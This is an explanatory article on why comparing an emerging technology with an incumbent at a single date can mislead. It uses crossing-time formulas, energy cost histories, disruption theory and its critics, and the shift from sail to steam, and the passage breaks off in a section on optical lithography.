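# Comparing new technologies with established ones: when a snapshot misleads about rapid progress

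## What does a comparison at a single date leave out?

People usually judge a new technology by comparing it with whatever already does the job. The established technology, method or group of people is the incumbent. The newcomer is an emerging technology while it is early in its development and its performance or cost is still changing quickly. A snapshot comparison compares the two at one date, with no information on how fast either is changing. It shows the size of the gap but not whether the gap is closing or widening, so it can make the newcomer's prospects look better or worse than they are.

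*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) illustrates the problem with the price histories of coal, nuclear power and solar panels. After inflation, the price of coal has moved up and down by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-run trend; by the mid-2010s coal cost about what it had in 1890. The first commercial nuclear plant opened in 1956, and solar cells had their first practical use two years later, powering the Vanguard I satellite. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States has since risen two- to threefold. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 in 2013. After inflation, the price fell by a factor of about 2,330, or roughly 13% a year on average, though the average since 1980 has been closer to 10%.

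These three series measure different things (a fuel, electricity, and the capacity to generate a watt in full sun), so they can be used to compare rates of change but not to rank the three by cost. Someone comparing nuclear and solar power with coal in the late 1950s would have found nuclear plants starting to supply electricity commercially and solar cells running a small satellite at a very high price per watt. That comparison would not have shown which of the two was going to get cheaper.

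### How long catching up takes

A comparison at a single date leaves out each technology's rate of improvement, which is the proportional change in its performance or cost per year. If performance grows by the same percentage every year, the absolute gains keep getting larger, and the line on an ordinary chart bends upwards. A logarithmic scale gives equal ratios equal space, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. On that scale, the same growth is a straight line, and its slope shows the rate of improvement. A cost that falls by a constant percentage each year is a straight line sloping down.

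With two straight lines it is easy to work out where they meet. Let the newcomer start at performance N₀ and improve at rate a, and let the incumbent start at I₀ and improve at rate b. After t years their performance is

N(t) = N₀ · exp(a·t)  and  I(t) = I₀ · exp(b·t).

The crossing is the point at which the newcomer equals the incumbent on a stated measure. Setting the two expressions equal at time T and dividing gives exp((a − b)·T) = I₀/N₀. Taking logarithms of both sides then gives

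T = ln(I₀/N₀) / (a − b).

In words, the crossing time is the logarithm of the performance ratio divided by the difference between the two rates. Take a newcomer one third as good as the incumbent, so that the ratio is 3 and its logarithm about 1.10. If the newcomer improves at 30% a year and the incumbent at 5%, the newcomer catches up in 1.10/0.25, or about 4.4 years. If the incumbent improves at 20%, the wait is about 11 years. (These are continuous rates, as if improvement compounded at every instant. With 30%, 5% and 20% as ordinary year-on-year increases, the answers are 5.1 and 13.7 years.)

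The same calculation for other starting points, with the newcomer always improving at a continuous 30% a year, gives these crossing times in years:

| Newcomer's starting performance | Incumbent at 0% | Incumbent at 5% | Incumbent at 20% | Incumbent at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half of the incumbent's | 2.3 | 2.8 | 6.9 | never |
| One third | 3.7 | 4.4 | 11.0 | never |
| One tenth | 7.7 | 9.2 | 23.0 | never |
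| One hundredth | 15.4 | 18.4 | 46.1 | never |

A snapshot supplies only the numerator of the fraction, the current gap, which matters less than one might expect because it enters through its logarithm. Against an incumbent improving at 5%, a newcomer that starts ten times further behind needs about nine more years. The denominator, the difference between the two rates of improvement, can matter much more. When the rates are close, a small error in either one can change the answer greatly. If the incumbent improves at 25% instead of 20%, the 11 years become 22.

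The formula is the same for costs, with the ratio of the newcomer's cost to the incumbent's in the numerator and the difference between their rates of decline in the denominator. Farmer and Lafond considered a hypothetical rival that cost one third as much as solar modules in 2013 and stayed at that price on average while modules fell by 10% a year. They expected modules to match the rival's price after about 11 years, in 2024, which agrees with the formula. They also gave a probability for the crossing at each date, because real prices do not follow straight lines exactly.

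### Five sources of error

Anyone who uses a comparison at a single date to predict the future can be wrong about five things: how fast the new technology is improving, how fast the established one is improving, which measure to use, which version of each to compare, and what limit either may be approaching.

A new technology may not be improving fast. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) divides technologies roughly into a large majority whose costs have stayed about flat after inflation and a smaller group whose costs have fallen exponentially. Carbon capture and storage, which has been used commercially in oil recovery for 50 years, belongs to the majority. Rates of improvement also vary widely within the smaller group. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the price of electric ranges fell by about 2% a year and the price of transistors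 by about 50%.

Solar power shows how large the resulting error can be. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, by nine modelling teams, of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and none reached 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year, which over ten years cuts them by four fifths rather than the roughly one quarter implied by the average projection. The teams offered these numbers as projections under given assumptions, not as forecasts, but climate policy relied on models of this kind.

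A technology's rate of progress may also depend on where people build it. In *Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) compared the construction costs of nuclear plants. Between the 1960s and the 2000s, costs rose about tenfold in the United States and at least twofold in France. In China, they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed fairly level since, which Liu and colleagues attribute mainly to domestic supply chains and stable regulation. (Their figures cover only construction and exclude interest, so the tenfold rise does not contradict the two- to threefold rise in the cost of American nuclear electricity.) A single price for nuclear power therefore doesn't show how the cost trend differs between countries.

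An established technology's costs also change, and the trend can reverse. McNerney, Farmer and Trancik (2010) found in *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* that the cost of coal-fired electricity in the United States fell by 90% between 1902 and 1970, then rose by 57% up to 2006. The earliest plants converted less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity. Average efficiency grew more than tenfold over about 80 years, then stopped rising at 32 to 34%. Construction costs also fell until around 1970, then began to rise, partly because of pollution controls. Expressed as continuous rates, the total cost fell by about 3.4% a year in the first period and rose by about 1.3% a year in the second. A rival that costs three times as much and gets cheaper by 10% a year would need about 17 years to match an incumbent on the first trend, but only about 10 years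 to match one on the second. A comparison at the starting date would look the same in both cases.

These changes can be abrupt. The International Renewable Energy Agency's report *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026) describes a shortage of gas turbines, caused partly by demand from data centres. The shortage roughly doubled the capital cost of a new gas-fired plant in the United States, to about $2,400 per kilowatt.

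The choice of measure is a less obvious difficulty, because the gap between two technologies and their rates of improvement both depend on it. The standard way to compare power plants is the levelised cost of electricity, which is the yearly repayment on the investment plus the yearly running costs, divided by the electricity the plant generates in a year. Dardour and colleagues report that in 2025 the cost of installing a large solar plant fell by 6%, but the levelised cost of solar electricity stayed at $44 per megawatt-hour. A higher cost of capital and slightly lower output per unit of capacity had cancelled the saving.

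The ranking can also depend on whether the cost includes batteries. Solar power's global average of $44 is below the cost of electricity from new gas plants even where gas is cheap, at $50 to $60. But a solar plant on its own produces nothing at night. For solar plants with enough batteries to deliver steady power with 95% reliability, the cost at good sites was a little under $85. That is more than gas power costs where gas is cheap, but less than it costs in markets such as Germany, Italy and Japan, where it approaches $100. The figure without batteries may matter most for a grid with plenty of other plants to cover the night, while the figure with batteries matters for a factory that must run around the clock.

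A comparison also depends on which version someone tested. In early 2026 the price of solar modules in Europe ranged from $0.07 a watt for the cheapest category to $0.25 for bifacial modules, which collect light on both faces, so two people could report prices more than three times apart on the same day and both be right. The age of the data matters at least as much. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) compared its own cost forecasts with around 570 scenarios from 13 integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy use and the climate and feed into the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. About 85% of the solar scenarios had higher costs than the median forecast, mostly because many of them started from a solar price that was already out of date. Once Baumgärtner and Farmer corrected the starting value, their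 median forecast agreed well with most of the scenarios.

Old data tend to make the faster-improving technology look worse than it is, and that technology is usually the newcomer if it has any prospect of overtaking the established one. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that solar module prices have fallen by 12% a year since 1990. At that rate, a price from five years ago is nearly twice the current one. Coal prices have no trend, so a five-year-old coal price is about as likely to be too low as too high.

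Finally, the lines may not stay straight. Many accounts of technology describe performance as an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Two technologies with the same performance today may be at different points on their curves, one with most of its improvement still to come and the other with almost none. The crossing that the formula predicts never happens if the newcomer levels off below the incumbent, and it comes earlier than predicted if the incumbent levels off first.

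Coal-fired electricity has a limit of this sort. McNerney and colleagues argue that even if plants became much cheaper to build, their owners would still have to buy coal, so the total cost could not fall below the cost of the fuel, which fluctuates. Wind power may have a limit as well. In 1980 the investment cost of wind was less than a tenth of that of solar, and it is now slightly higher. Baumgärtner and Farmer explain the reversal by separating the cost of turbines from the other costs of wind power. Turbines have become cheaper by about 4% a year, but the remaining costs, such as installation and permits, have not fallen, plausibly because bigger turbines are harder to put up. If that continues, the cost of wind power will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar will keep falling, to about $8 in 2050, or $12 to $15 if deployment slows.

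There is reason to doubt cost floors, however. Way and colleagues show that solar costs repeatedly fell below the minimums that modellers had assumed, and they know of no empirical evidence for such minimums. The floor for wind has a better basis, since it comes from a component that has stayed flat for almost three decades. Even so, Dardour and colleagues put the worldwide average for new onshore wind in 2025 at $33, which is already below that floor. Without China, where wind costs $27, the average is $51. So the floor seems to reflect costs in typical countries more than a physical limit. Researchers also disagree about whether solar costs are levelling off. Dardour and colleagues describe solar as a maturing technology and expect installation costs to fall by about 40% over the coming decade. That is around 5% a year, compared with about 14% a year since 2010, and much slower than the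 trend that Baumgärtner and Farmer extend.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score systems such as AI models, and no system can get more than 100% of the tasks right. Scores close to that limit can't keep growing by a steady percentage, so the crossing formula suits costs and speeds better than scores.

### When a snapshot is the right comparison

The choice of what to use today depends on the current gap. A utility that needs electricity soon has to order a plant that is available now, at the current price. More than 90% of large renewable projects commissioned in 2025 delivered electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant, according to Dardour and colleagues. The utility can act on this without knowing whether solar costs will fall by 5% or 12% a year, provided that the comparison uses current prices and a measure that fits its needs.

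The rate of improvement matters when the buyer can wait. The installed cost of a four-hour grid battery fell by nearly 30% in 2025, to around $140 per kilowatt-hour. A utility that had delayed its order by a year would have paid that much less, but it would have had no battery during that year.

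## Do new technologies usually start worse and then overtake?

Some new technologies start out worse than established ones and then overtake them, but researchers who have looked at whole markets find this pattern in only a minority of technologies. When a new technology does badly in a comparison, its supporters often reply that new technologies always start out worse. Two theories from business research give them some backing, and both fit some famous cases. Richard Foster, a McKinsey consultant, argued in *Innovation: The Attacker's Advantage* (1986) that each technology's performance follows an S-curve, and that established firms fail when they stay on an old curve while a newcomer climbs a higher one. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School argued in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997) that a newcomer can be worse on the main measure, find buyers who value something else, and improve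 until it satisfies the incumbent's customers as well.

### Foster's curve and Christensen's disk drives

Foster's S-curve relates performance to research effort, not time. *Choosing Technology* (Gans, Kearney and colleagues, 2020) attributes its shape to a change in what researchers do. At first they explore, and much of their work leads nowhere, so performance hardly improves. Once they know which designs work, the same effort brings much larger gains. The gains shrink again as the technology nears a physical limit or the limits of its design. A new technology that looks much worse than the established one may therefore only be at the flat start of its curve. Because the curve depends on effort, a flat stretch on a chart of performance over time may only mean that few people were working on the problem.

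*Disruptive Innovation* (Christensen, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) restates Christensen's explanation of why well-run companies lose to inferior products. In many industries, products improve faster than customers' needs grow, so incumbents eventually sell more performance than some customers can use. Most innovations are "sustaining", meaning they improve a product in ways its main customers already value. A "disruptive" innovation is worse by those customers' standards but may be smaller, cheaper or more convenient, which appeals to buyers at the edge of the market. Incumbents tend to pass it up because their best customers don't want it and the profit margins are low.

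The theory grew out of the history of hard disk drives. In the late 1970s mainframe computers stored data on disks 14 inches across, and mainframe makers wanted drives that held 300 to 400 megabytes. Between 1978 and 1980 several new companies introduced 8-inch drives that held 10 to 40 megabytes. These held far too little for mainframes but suited minicomputers, which were cheaper and more compact. The capacity of 8-inch drives then grew by more than 40% a year, and by the mid-1980s they could serve the smaller mainframes. Two thirds of the companies that made 14-inch drives never introduced an 8-inch one.

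Much the same happened with 5.25-inch drives, which a new company, Seagate, introduced in 1980. In 1981 a typical 8-inch drive held 60 megabytes and a 5.25-inch drive held 10. The larger drive also found data about five times faster and cost $50 per megabyte, compared with $200 for the smaller one. But the smaller drive weighed 6 pounds instead of 21 and sold for $2,000 instead of $3,000, which mattered more to makers of desktop computers. A minicomputer maker and a desktop maker could have compared the two drives in 1981 and reached opposite conclusions. By the time 3.5-inch drives appeared in 1984, Seagate was an established company. It had prototypes by 1985 but shelved them because its desktop customers showed little interest, and for a time it lost its lead in the industry.

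In Christensen's account, a newcomer can win before the crossing, because it only has to become good enough for the incumbent's customers. The crossing formula still applies if customers' needs replace the incumbent's performance. Suppose a newcomer's performance is 10 and grows at 30% a year, while the incumbent's is 100 and grows at 20%. Customers need 50, and their needs grow at 10%. With continuous rates, the newcomer meets those needs after ln(5)/0.20, or about 8 years, but takes ln(10)/0.10, or about 23 years, to match the incumbent. After 8 years its performance is still less than a quarter of the incumbent's, so someone comparing the two then would see a large gap, although customers could already switch.

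In his two-part 1992 paper *Exploring the Limits of the Technology S-Curve*, Christensen accepted that S-curves describe how one technology replaces another across an industry, but doubted that a single firm could use them to decide when to switch. Disk-drive components did follow S-curves, but the curves levelled off at different points in different firms, and some firms got far more out of an existing technology than others. A firm that expects a technology to stop improving will stop funding improvements, so the forecast itself can cause the curve to flatten. Firms that switched early to new components gained no strategic advantage over firms that kept improving the old ones.

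New sizes of drive started in markets that judged drives by different qualities, so a chart of the qualities that mattered to the incumbent's customers did not show what made the new drives attractive.

Gans and colleagues also argue that a curve's shape depends partly on what firms choose to do. Better Place and Tesla both planned their electric cars around lithium-ion batteries. Better Place accepted the batteries then available and built stations where drivers could swap them. Fewer than 1,500 of its cars sold, and it went out of business in 2013. Tesla started with an expensive sports car and kept working on the battery. Lithium-ion batteries became 90% cheaper between 2010 and 2018, mostly too late for Better Place. The two companies had very different prospects with the same technology, but a comparison of only two companies, chosen with hindsight, can't show that Tesla's strategy was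 generally better.

### How often newcomers overtake

In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined how performance changed over time for 14 technologies in four markets: computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. Performance typically stayed flat for long periods and then jumped sharply. The performance paths of rival technologies crossed more than once in some cases and never in others.

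*Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) then extended the work to 36 technologies in seven markets, adding lighting, music recording and painkillers. Sood and Tellis followed each technology for about 50 years on average. They define a technology by the scientific principle it rests on, so incandescent bulbs and LEDs are two technologies, while large and compact fluorescent lamps are one. They included every such technology that had ever gone on sale in each market, which makes their sample much better evidence than a collection of well-known successes.

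They compared each newcomer, at its commercial launch, with the best technology then on the market, using the market's main measure of performance (storage capacity for computer memory, for example). About 47% of the newcomers started behind and 53% started ahead. Only 16% of the 36 technologies started behind and then overtook, which is about one in three of those that started behind.

Only 12% of the newcomers that started behind cost less than the incumbent technology at launch, so they were rarely the cheap alternatives that Christensen describes. But as he expected, a newcomer with a lower price was more likely to overtake. New companies were also less important than in his account. Established firms introduced slightly more than half of the technologies that started behind, and new companies with such technologies accounted for only 8% of the cases in which one technology overtook another.

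A comparison at one date can mislead even after a newcomer has taken the lead, as happened in lighting. Gas-discharge lamps pass a current through gas at low pressure, and arc-discharge lamps strike an arc between two electrodes in gas at high pressure. Gas discharge did not improve for many years, and arc discharge, which improved every few years after its launch, overtook it. After almost 20 years, gas discharge improved substantially and retook the lead. Anyone who had measured its rate of improvement during the period without progress would have got zero and had good reason to think it would not improve again. Sood and Tellis found four cases in which the performance curves of two technologies crossed more than once, two in lighting and two in computer memory.

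Part of the stepped pattern may come from measuring each technology by its best available product. That measure stays flat until a better product comes out, even if engineers are making steady progress. This could explain a standstill of a few years more easily than one of two decades.

Their main measures also leave out cost, because they could not get performance per dollar for most markets. When they repeated the analysis for printers using resolution per dollar, they found that one technology overtook another only once, when inkjet printers passed dot-matrix printers in 1987. Better performance also did not quickly bring higher sales. Incandescent lamps kept most of the lighting market for decades after other lamps had overtaken them in performance. Across the sample, a firm with the new technology passed the largest incumbent firm about ten years after the technology had moved ahead.

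### Estimating a ceiling from early data

Even when a technology does follow an S-curve, a forecaster can learn very little from its early data about where it will level off. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic,

P(t) = K / (1 + ((K − P₀)/P₀) · exp(−r·t)),

where P₀ is the starting performance, K is the ceiling and r is the initial rate of improvement when performance is far below the ceiling. Take two technologies that both start at 1. One has a ceiling of 100 and r = 0.31, and the other has a ceiling of 1,000 and r = 0.30.

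| Year | Performance with a ceiling of 100 | Performance with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 10.8 | 10.9 |
| 12 | 29.4 | 35.3 |
| 20 | 83.3 | 287.7 |
| 30 | 99.1 | 890.2 |

The two curves stay within 2% of each other for the first eight years, while performance grows more than tenfold. By year 20 the technology with the higher ceiling is more than three times as good as the other, and by year 30 it is nine times as good. If the incumbent's performance stays at 200, the technology with the higher ceiling passes it after about 18 years, and the other never does.

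The ceiling has a large effect only once performance is a sizeable fraction of it, because the rate of improvement at any moment is r·(1 − P/K), where P is performance and K is the ceiling. When performance is 3, a ceiling of 100 reduces that rate by 3%, and a ceiling of 1,000 reduces it by 0.3%. A tiny difference in r is enough to hide the gap between them, and real measurements usually have errors larger than 2%. The curve bends at half the ceiling, which the technology with the lower ceiling reaches after about 15 years and the other after about 23. A forecaster who fits an S-curve before the bend can get almost any ceiling, depending on small errors in the data.

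Forecasters can sometimes use physics to find a ceiling that they can't estimate from the data. A solar cell with a single light-absorbing junction, for instance, can convert at most about a third of the energy in sunlight into electricity. But this limit applies to one design, and cells with several stacked junctions have gone well beyond it. So a forecaster who uses a physical limit also has to judge whether engineers will find a way to change the design. The steps that Sood and Tellis found make ceilings even harder to estimate. An S-curve fitted to the performance of gas-discharge lamps during their long standstill would have put the ceiling at the level they had already reached.

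### Christensen's own cases

Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested the theory of disruption on the examples that Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor had chosen to illustrate it. For *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), they surveyed 79 experts about 77 cases from Christensen's first two books on the theory. They asked about four elements of each case: whether incumbents had been steadily improving their products, whether those improvements had exceeded customers' needs, whether incumbents had been able to respond, and whether they had floundered as a result.

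The experts saw no meaningful record of steady improvement in 31% of the cases. Nineteenth-century butchers, for example, had used the same tools for decades before large meatpacking companies displaced them. In 39% of the cases the experts doubted that incumbents could have responded. Post offices could hardly have become e-mail companies, since their managers had little control even over prices and working practices. In 38% the incumbents did not flounder. Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four elements.

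The most damaging result is that in 78% of the cases, the experts did not think incumbents were offering, or were about to offer, more than their customers could use. Asked whether surgery had gone beyond patients' needs before less invasive methods arrived, one expert asked what that would mean: "too little risk of death?" If customers still want more performance, the newcomer has to match the incumbent's performance or offer something that makes up for the difference. In the earlier example, the wait could be 23 years instead of 8.

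Defenders of the theory objected to the test. In *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman), Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School complains that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts are too few for 77 industries. The first objection does not help the theory much, because adding requirements cannot increase the number of cases that meet all of them. The small number of experts is a real weakness. Suppose each answer had a 90% chance of being right. A case with all four elements would then be recorded as having them only about two times in three, so the true number might be nearer 11 than 7. That would still be a small minority, especially among examples picked to support the theory.

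Christensen defended his theory partly by appealing to definitions. *What is disruptive innovation* (Christensen, 2015) restricts the term "disruptive innovation" to newcomers that start either with undemanding customers at the low end of a market or with people who had not been customers at all. By this definition, Uber did not disrupt the taxi business, even though it transformed it. The definition answers some of the criticism, since a newcomer that starts behind on Sood and Tellis's main measure need not be disruptive in this narrower sense. But it also makes the theory less useful for learning what usually happens to inferior newcomers.

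There is some evidence that the theory can predict outcomes. Christensen and colleagues note that forecasts matched later events in four of six industries. They also cite a study by Raynor of 48 new ventures at the chipmaker Intel, about 10% of which survived. Researchers who did not know the outcomes classified the ventures from their business plans, and using the theory significantly improved their predictions of which would survive, in the statistical sense. Business students also made better predictions after basic instruction in the theory. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the student experiment was small and that survival is a rough stand-in for market leadership.

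King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, replies that the Intel study might support the narrower idea that firms do better at sustaining innovations. The study also examined whether ventures survived inside one company, which is a different question from whether a worse technology catches up with a better one.

Some of Christensen's forecasts about particular technologies clearly failed. He and Joseph Bower thought that companies were ignoring 1.8-inch disk drives just as they had ignored earlier small drives, and that new competitors would displace those that stayed with 2.5 inches. When an executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals disagreed, they replied that he was making exactly the mistake they had warned about. But the 2.5-inch drive survived, and by 2015 no one was making 1.8-inch drives. In 2003 Christensen and Raynor predicted that ultrasound would displace X-ray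 imaging, but X-ray imaging then improved so much that ultrasound remained a specialised tool. Both 1.8-inch drives and ultrasound fit the theory's criteria, but that was not enough to predict what would happen.

### How much comes from studying winners

Whether a technology starts worse also depends on what counts as its start. Sood and Tellis began with the first commercial product, but they note that scientists had often discovered the underlying principle years or decades earlier. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (2015), Jeffrey Funk and Christopher Magee examine 13 technologies whose cost or performance improved significantly before anyone produced them commercially. The improvements came from research in which scientists created new materials, changed manufacturing processes and made features smaller.

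Christensen's newcomers improve while they serve a small market. Funk and Magee show that a technology can also improve a great deal with no market at all, which is a problem for forecasting methods that tie progress to cumulative production. Their findings may help explain why more than half of Sood and Tellis's newcomers started ahead of the incumbent. Some had probably been much worse while they were still in the laboratory. But Funk and Magee deliberately chose technologies that had improved, so their work can't show how often this happens.

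The first working version of a new technology is probably nearly always worse than the established one, because an inventor who wants to show that something works at all will usually sacrifice other qualities to do so. The most famous exception is the atomic bomb, which was far more powerful than any conventional bomb from its first use.

Overtaking is much less regular, and the habit of studying winners makes it look much more common than it is. A historian who works backwards from today's dominant technologies will find many that started badly, but technologies that started badly and stayed bad leave fewer histories. Even when newcomers succeed as a group, the odds for any one of them can be poor. King and Baatartogtokh found that in at least 30% of Christensen's cases, new opportunities had set off a rush of companies, as with fast food after the Second World War and online business in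 the 1990s. New companies produced most of the big winners largely because there were so many of them. People remember the winners, but if a hundred start-ups each have a 1% chance of success, only about one can be expected to succeed.

Sood and Tellis's figure of one in three is the best available correction for this, but it is too high for an invention still in the laboratory, because their sample leaves out everything that never reached the market. For a product already on sale, the figure may be too low, because some newcomers had not had enough time to overtake the incumbents. LED lighting, for example, went on sale in 1971, well behind the incumbents, and had not overtaken them when the lighting data ended in 2000, but it has since done so and replaced most of the older lamps.

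In Sood and Tellis's data, a technology that had improved more over the previous year was more likely to overtake. A buyer or investor who knows only that a newcomer is behind could reasonably start by assuming it has about a one-in-three chance of overtaking, but should revise that estimate substantially given good evidence of how fast it is improving.

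## When does the incumbent keep its lead?

An incumbent tends to keep its lead when it is still improving and the newcomer depends on other technologies that aren't ready. Many advances help both sides, so they do little to close the gap. The crossing formula therefore requires the incumbent's rate of improvement as well as the newcomer's. A common way to miss the incumbent's improvement is to compare later versions of the newcomer with a frozen baseline, an incumbent's score that was measured only once. This may do less harm when the incumbents are human experts than when they are machines.

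### Steam and sail, route by route

Steamships and sailing ships competed for most of the nineteenth century, and the economic historian C. Knick Harley worked out when steam caught up on each route. His chapter in *Change and Adaptation in Maritime History* (Fischer and Panting, 1985) explains why the timing depended on distance. Wind was free, but a steamer had to carry coal, and on a longer voyage the coal took up more of the space that could have held paying cargo. Refuelling on the way didn't help much because British coal was competitive in most of the world until late in the century. A steamer either carried its own coal or paid someone else to bring it to a port along the route.

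In the mid-1850s, by Harley's estimate, a steamer could carry a million ton-miles of bulk cargo for £138 on a voyage of 500 miles, £150 on one of 3,000 miles and £183 on one of 10,000. Engines at that time burned about 5 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. That fell to 3.5 pounds by the mid-1860s and to about 2.1 with compound engines, which expand the steam in two stages. By 1890, engines with three stages needed only 1.5 pounds. As engines burned less coal, the cost per ton-mile rose less with distance. In the early 1870s, a million ton-miles cost £100 on a voyage of 1,000 miles and only £115 on one of 10,000.

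*Break-Even Distance between Sail and Steam, 1850-1890* states that a steamer built in 1855 needed about 40% of its cargo space for coal to cross the Atlantic. This seems high for an ordinary cargo ship, since costs in Harley's figures rise by only 9% between 500 and 3,000 miles. It may be more accurate for fast ships, which burn more coal.

Harley dated the point at which steam could compete with sail for bulk cargo on each route:

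| Approximate date | Voyage | Distance in miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1855 | Northern Europe | 500 |
| 1865 | Mediterranean fruit and cotton | up to 3,000 |
| 1870 | North Atlantic grain | 3,000 |
| 1870 | Bombay | 6,200 by the Suez Canal, 11,500 round Africa |
| 1875 | New Orleans cotton | 5,000 |
| 1880 | Calcutta | 8,200 by the canal, 11,500 round Africa |
| 1895 | West coast of America, grain and ore | 13,500 to San Francisco |

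In 1870 a merchant with grain in New York could reasonably choose steam, but one with grain in San Francisco still had good reason to choose sail. Bombay is out of order because the Suez Canal, which opened in 1869, nearly halved the distance for steamers but was unsuitable for sailing ships. Even so, sailing ships still made up about a third of the tonnage arriving in Britain from Bombay and Sind throughout the 1870s.

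Whether steam beat sail also depended on the cargo. *From Sail to Steam* (2025), which examines trade with nineteenth-century Barcelona, finds that steam cut travel times by roughly 61 to 70%, and by more in winter. Speed mattered most for mail. Letters from London to Bombay took an average of 108 days by sailing ship between 1824 and 1832, but by 1840 they took 39 days by rail and steamship, crossing Egypt overland. Steam was therefore clearly better for mail to India about 30 years before it could compete for bulk cargo. The gains from switching to steam also varied between countries, and Yrjö Kaukiainen's *Coal and Canvas* (2004) notes that they depended above all on national wages and the cost of capital.

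### Sail was getting cheaper too

Between the early 1870s and 1890, steam freight rates from Bombay fell by 5.7% a year. Over almost the same period, the rates that sailing ships charged for grain from San Francisco fell by 4.3% a year. These are prices on two different routes, but they give a rough idea of how fast each technology was improving. If steam had started out 20% more expensive than sail on some route, it would have taken about 13 years to catch up with prices falling at this pace. It would have taken about three years if sail prices had not fallen.

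Harley breaks both declines down by cause, and most of the causes are the same. Ships became cheaper to build, steel hulls weighed less than iron ones, and larger vessels cost less to run per ton. Wire rope and better rigging let sailing ships operate with about 20% fewer men. Of the larger causes, only the saving in coal was unique to steam. It accounted for 1.1 percentage points a year of steam's decline, a little over half of which came from the space and weight freed by carrying less coal. Someone who counted every improvement in steamships as a gain on sail would have expected steam to overtake sail much too early.

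An incumbent can also get cheaper without technical progress. British yards building iron ships drove down the price of ships from the 1850s. Wooden shipbuilders in Maine and eastern Canada had few other job options, so they accepted the lower price. Wages in Maine's shipyards were about the same in 1880 as in 1850, while wages in Britain and elsewhere in the United States rose by about half. The Canadian yards competed vigorously until the 1870s and closed only in the 1880s, although iron had largely replaced wood in British yards by the 1860s.

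Owners also kept old sailing ships at sea long after it had stopped making sense to build new ones. Building a ship made up about a third of the long-run cost of shipping, and an owner could not recover that money by leaving the ship in port. As long as freight rates covered the other two thirds, it paid to keep sailing. A new technology can therefore become competitive on cost well before it takes most of the traffic. On the longest voyages, from Europe to the west coast of America and back, sailing ships still carried most of the cargo until the First World War, about 20 years after steam had become competitive there.

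### Did the threat from steam improve the sailing ship?

Some writers go further and claim that sailing ships improved because steam threatened them. They call this the sailing ship effect and expect it in other incumbents too. In *Inventing the Ship* (1935), the sociologist S. Colum Gilfillan argued that the sailing ship reached its finest form during its decline, and that the steamer was part of the reason. W. H. Ward named the effect in a 1967 article. Later writers, including Richard Foster, treated it as an important source of innovation. The idea is plausible because a firm about to lose its customers has more reason to look for improvements than one with no rival.

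If the effect is real, an incumbent's past rate of improvement is a poor guide to its future rate, because the incumbent will improve faster once a rival arrives. In the earlier example of a newcomer one third as good as the incumbent, competition that raised the incumbent's rate from 5% to 20% a year would lengthen the time the newcomer needs to catch up from about 4 years to 11.

But sail could improve alongside steam for reasons other than competition from it. Steam tugs made bigger sailing ships practical by towing them in and out of harbour, and steel hulls were as useful under sail as under steam. Howells (2002), in *The Response of Old Technology Incumbents to Technological Competition*, re-examined two cases that others had presented as model examples of the sailing ship effect and found it in neither. He concluded that if it happens at all, it is probably rare. Mendonça (2013), in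 *The “sailing ship effect”*, objected that in the original case, builders had modernised the merchant sailing ship before steamships became effective competitors, so the improvements can't have been a response to that competition.

More recent papers on the dispute use statistics. *Is the "sailing-ship effect" misnamed?* (De Liso, Arima and Filatrella, 2023) reanalysed sail and steam and found that the effect did occur. Mendonça himself has published two tests with Bruno Damásio, both using the average size of British merchant ships to measure technical progress. *Modeling insurgent-incumbent dynamics* (Damásio and Mendonça, 2018) found that from 1814 to 1865, changes in sailing ships helped to predict later changes in steamships, but not the reverse. *Leader-follower dynamics in real historical time* (Damásio and Mendonça, 2022) found that from 1865 to 1914, changes in sailing ships followed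 changes in steamships.

These results are rather fragile. In both periods, a standard linear test found no link in either direction. The links appeared only when Damásio and Mendonça sorted each year's growth into five categories, from very slow to very fast, and estimated how the category in one year depended on the categories in the year before. Each period has only about 50 years, and there are 25 possible pairs of steam and sail growth categories, so each pair has about two observations on average.

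Average ship size is also an awkward measure of improvement, because steam took over the short routes first. If the ships on those routes were small, the average sailing ship would have become larger even if nobody had built a better one. So there is good evidence that sailing ships kept improving while they competed with steam, but not that steam caused the improvement. The disagreement continues, and De Liso (2026), in *Technological paradigms, sailing-ship effect, presumptive anomaly*, still treats the sailing-ship effect as real. A forecaster should allow for an incumbent that keeps improving, but has weaker grounds for expecting that improvement to speed up.

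### The predicted end of optical lithography

In optical lithography, chip makers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive material called a resist. Experts have predicted the end of this method many times, and engineers joked that it was always seven years away. According to *FAB Expectations*, published in 2008 by SPIE, the international society for optics and photonics, such predictions went back at least 30 years, to when the smallest features were about one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across.

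The predictions had a basis in physics. Light can't print features much smaller than its own wavelength without special measures, and the usual formula for the smallest printable feature is

R = k₁ · λ / NA,

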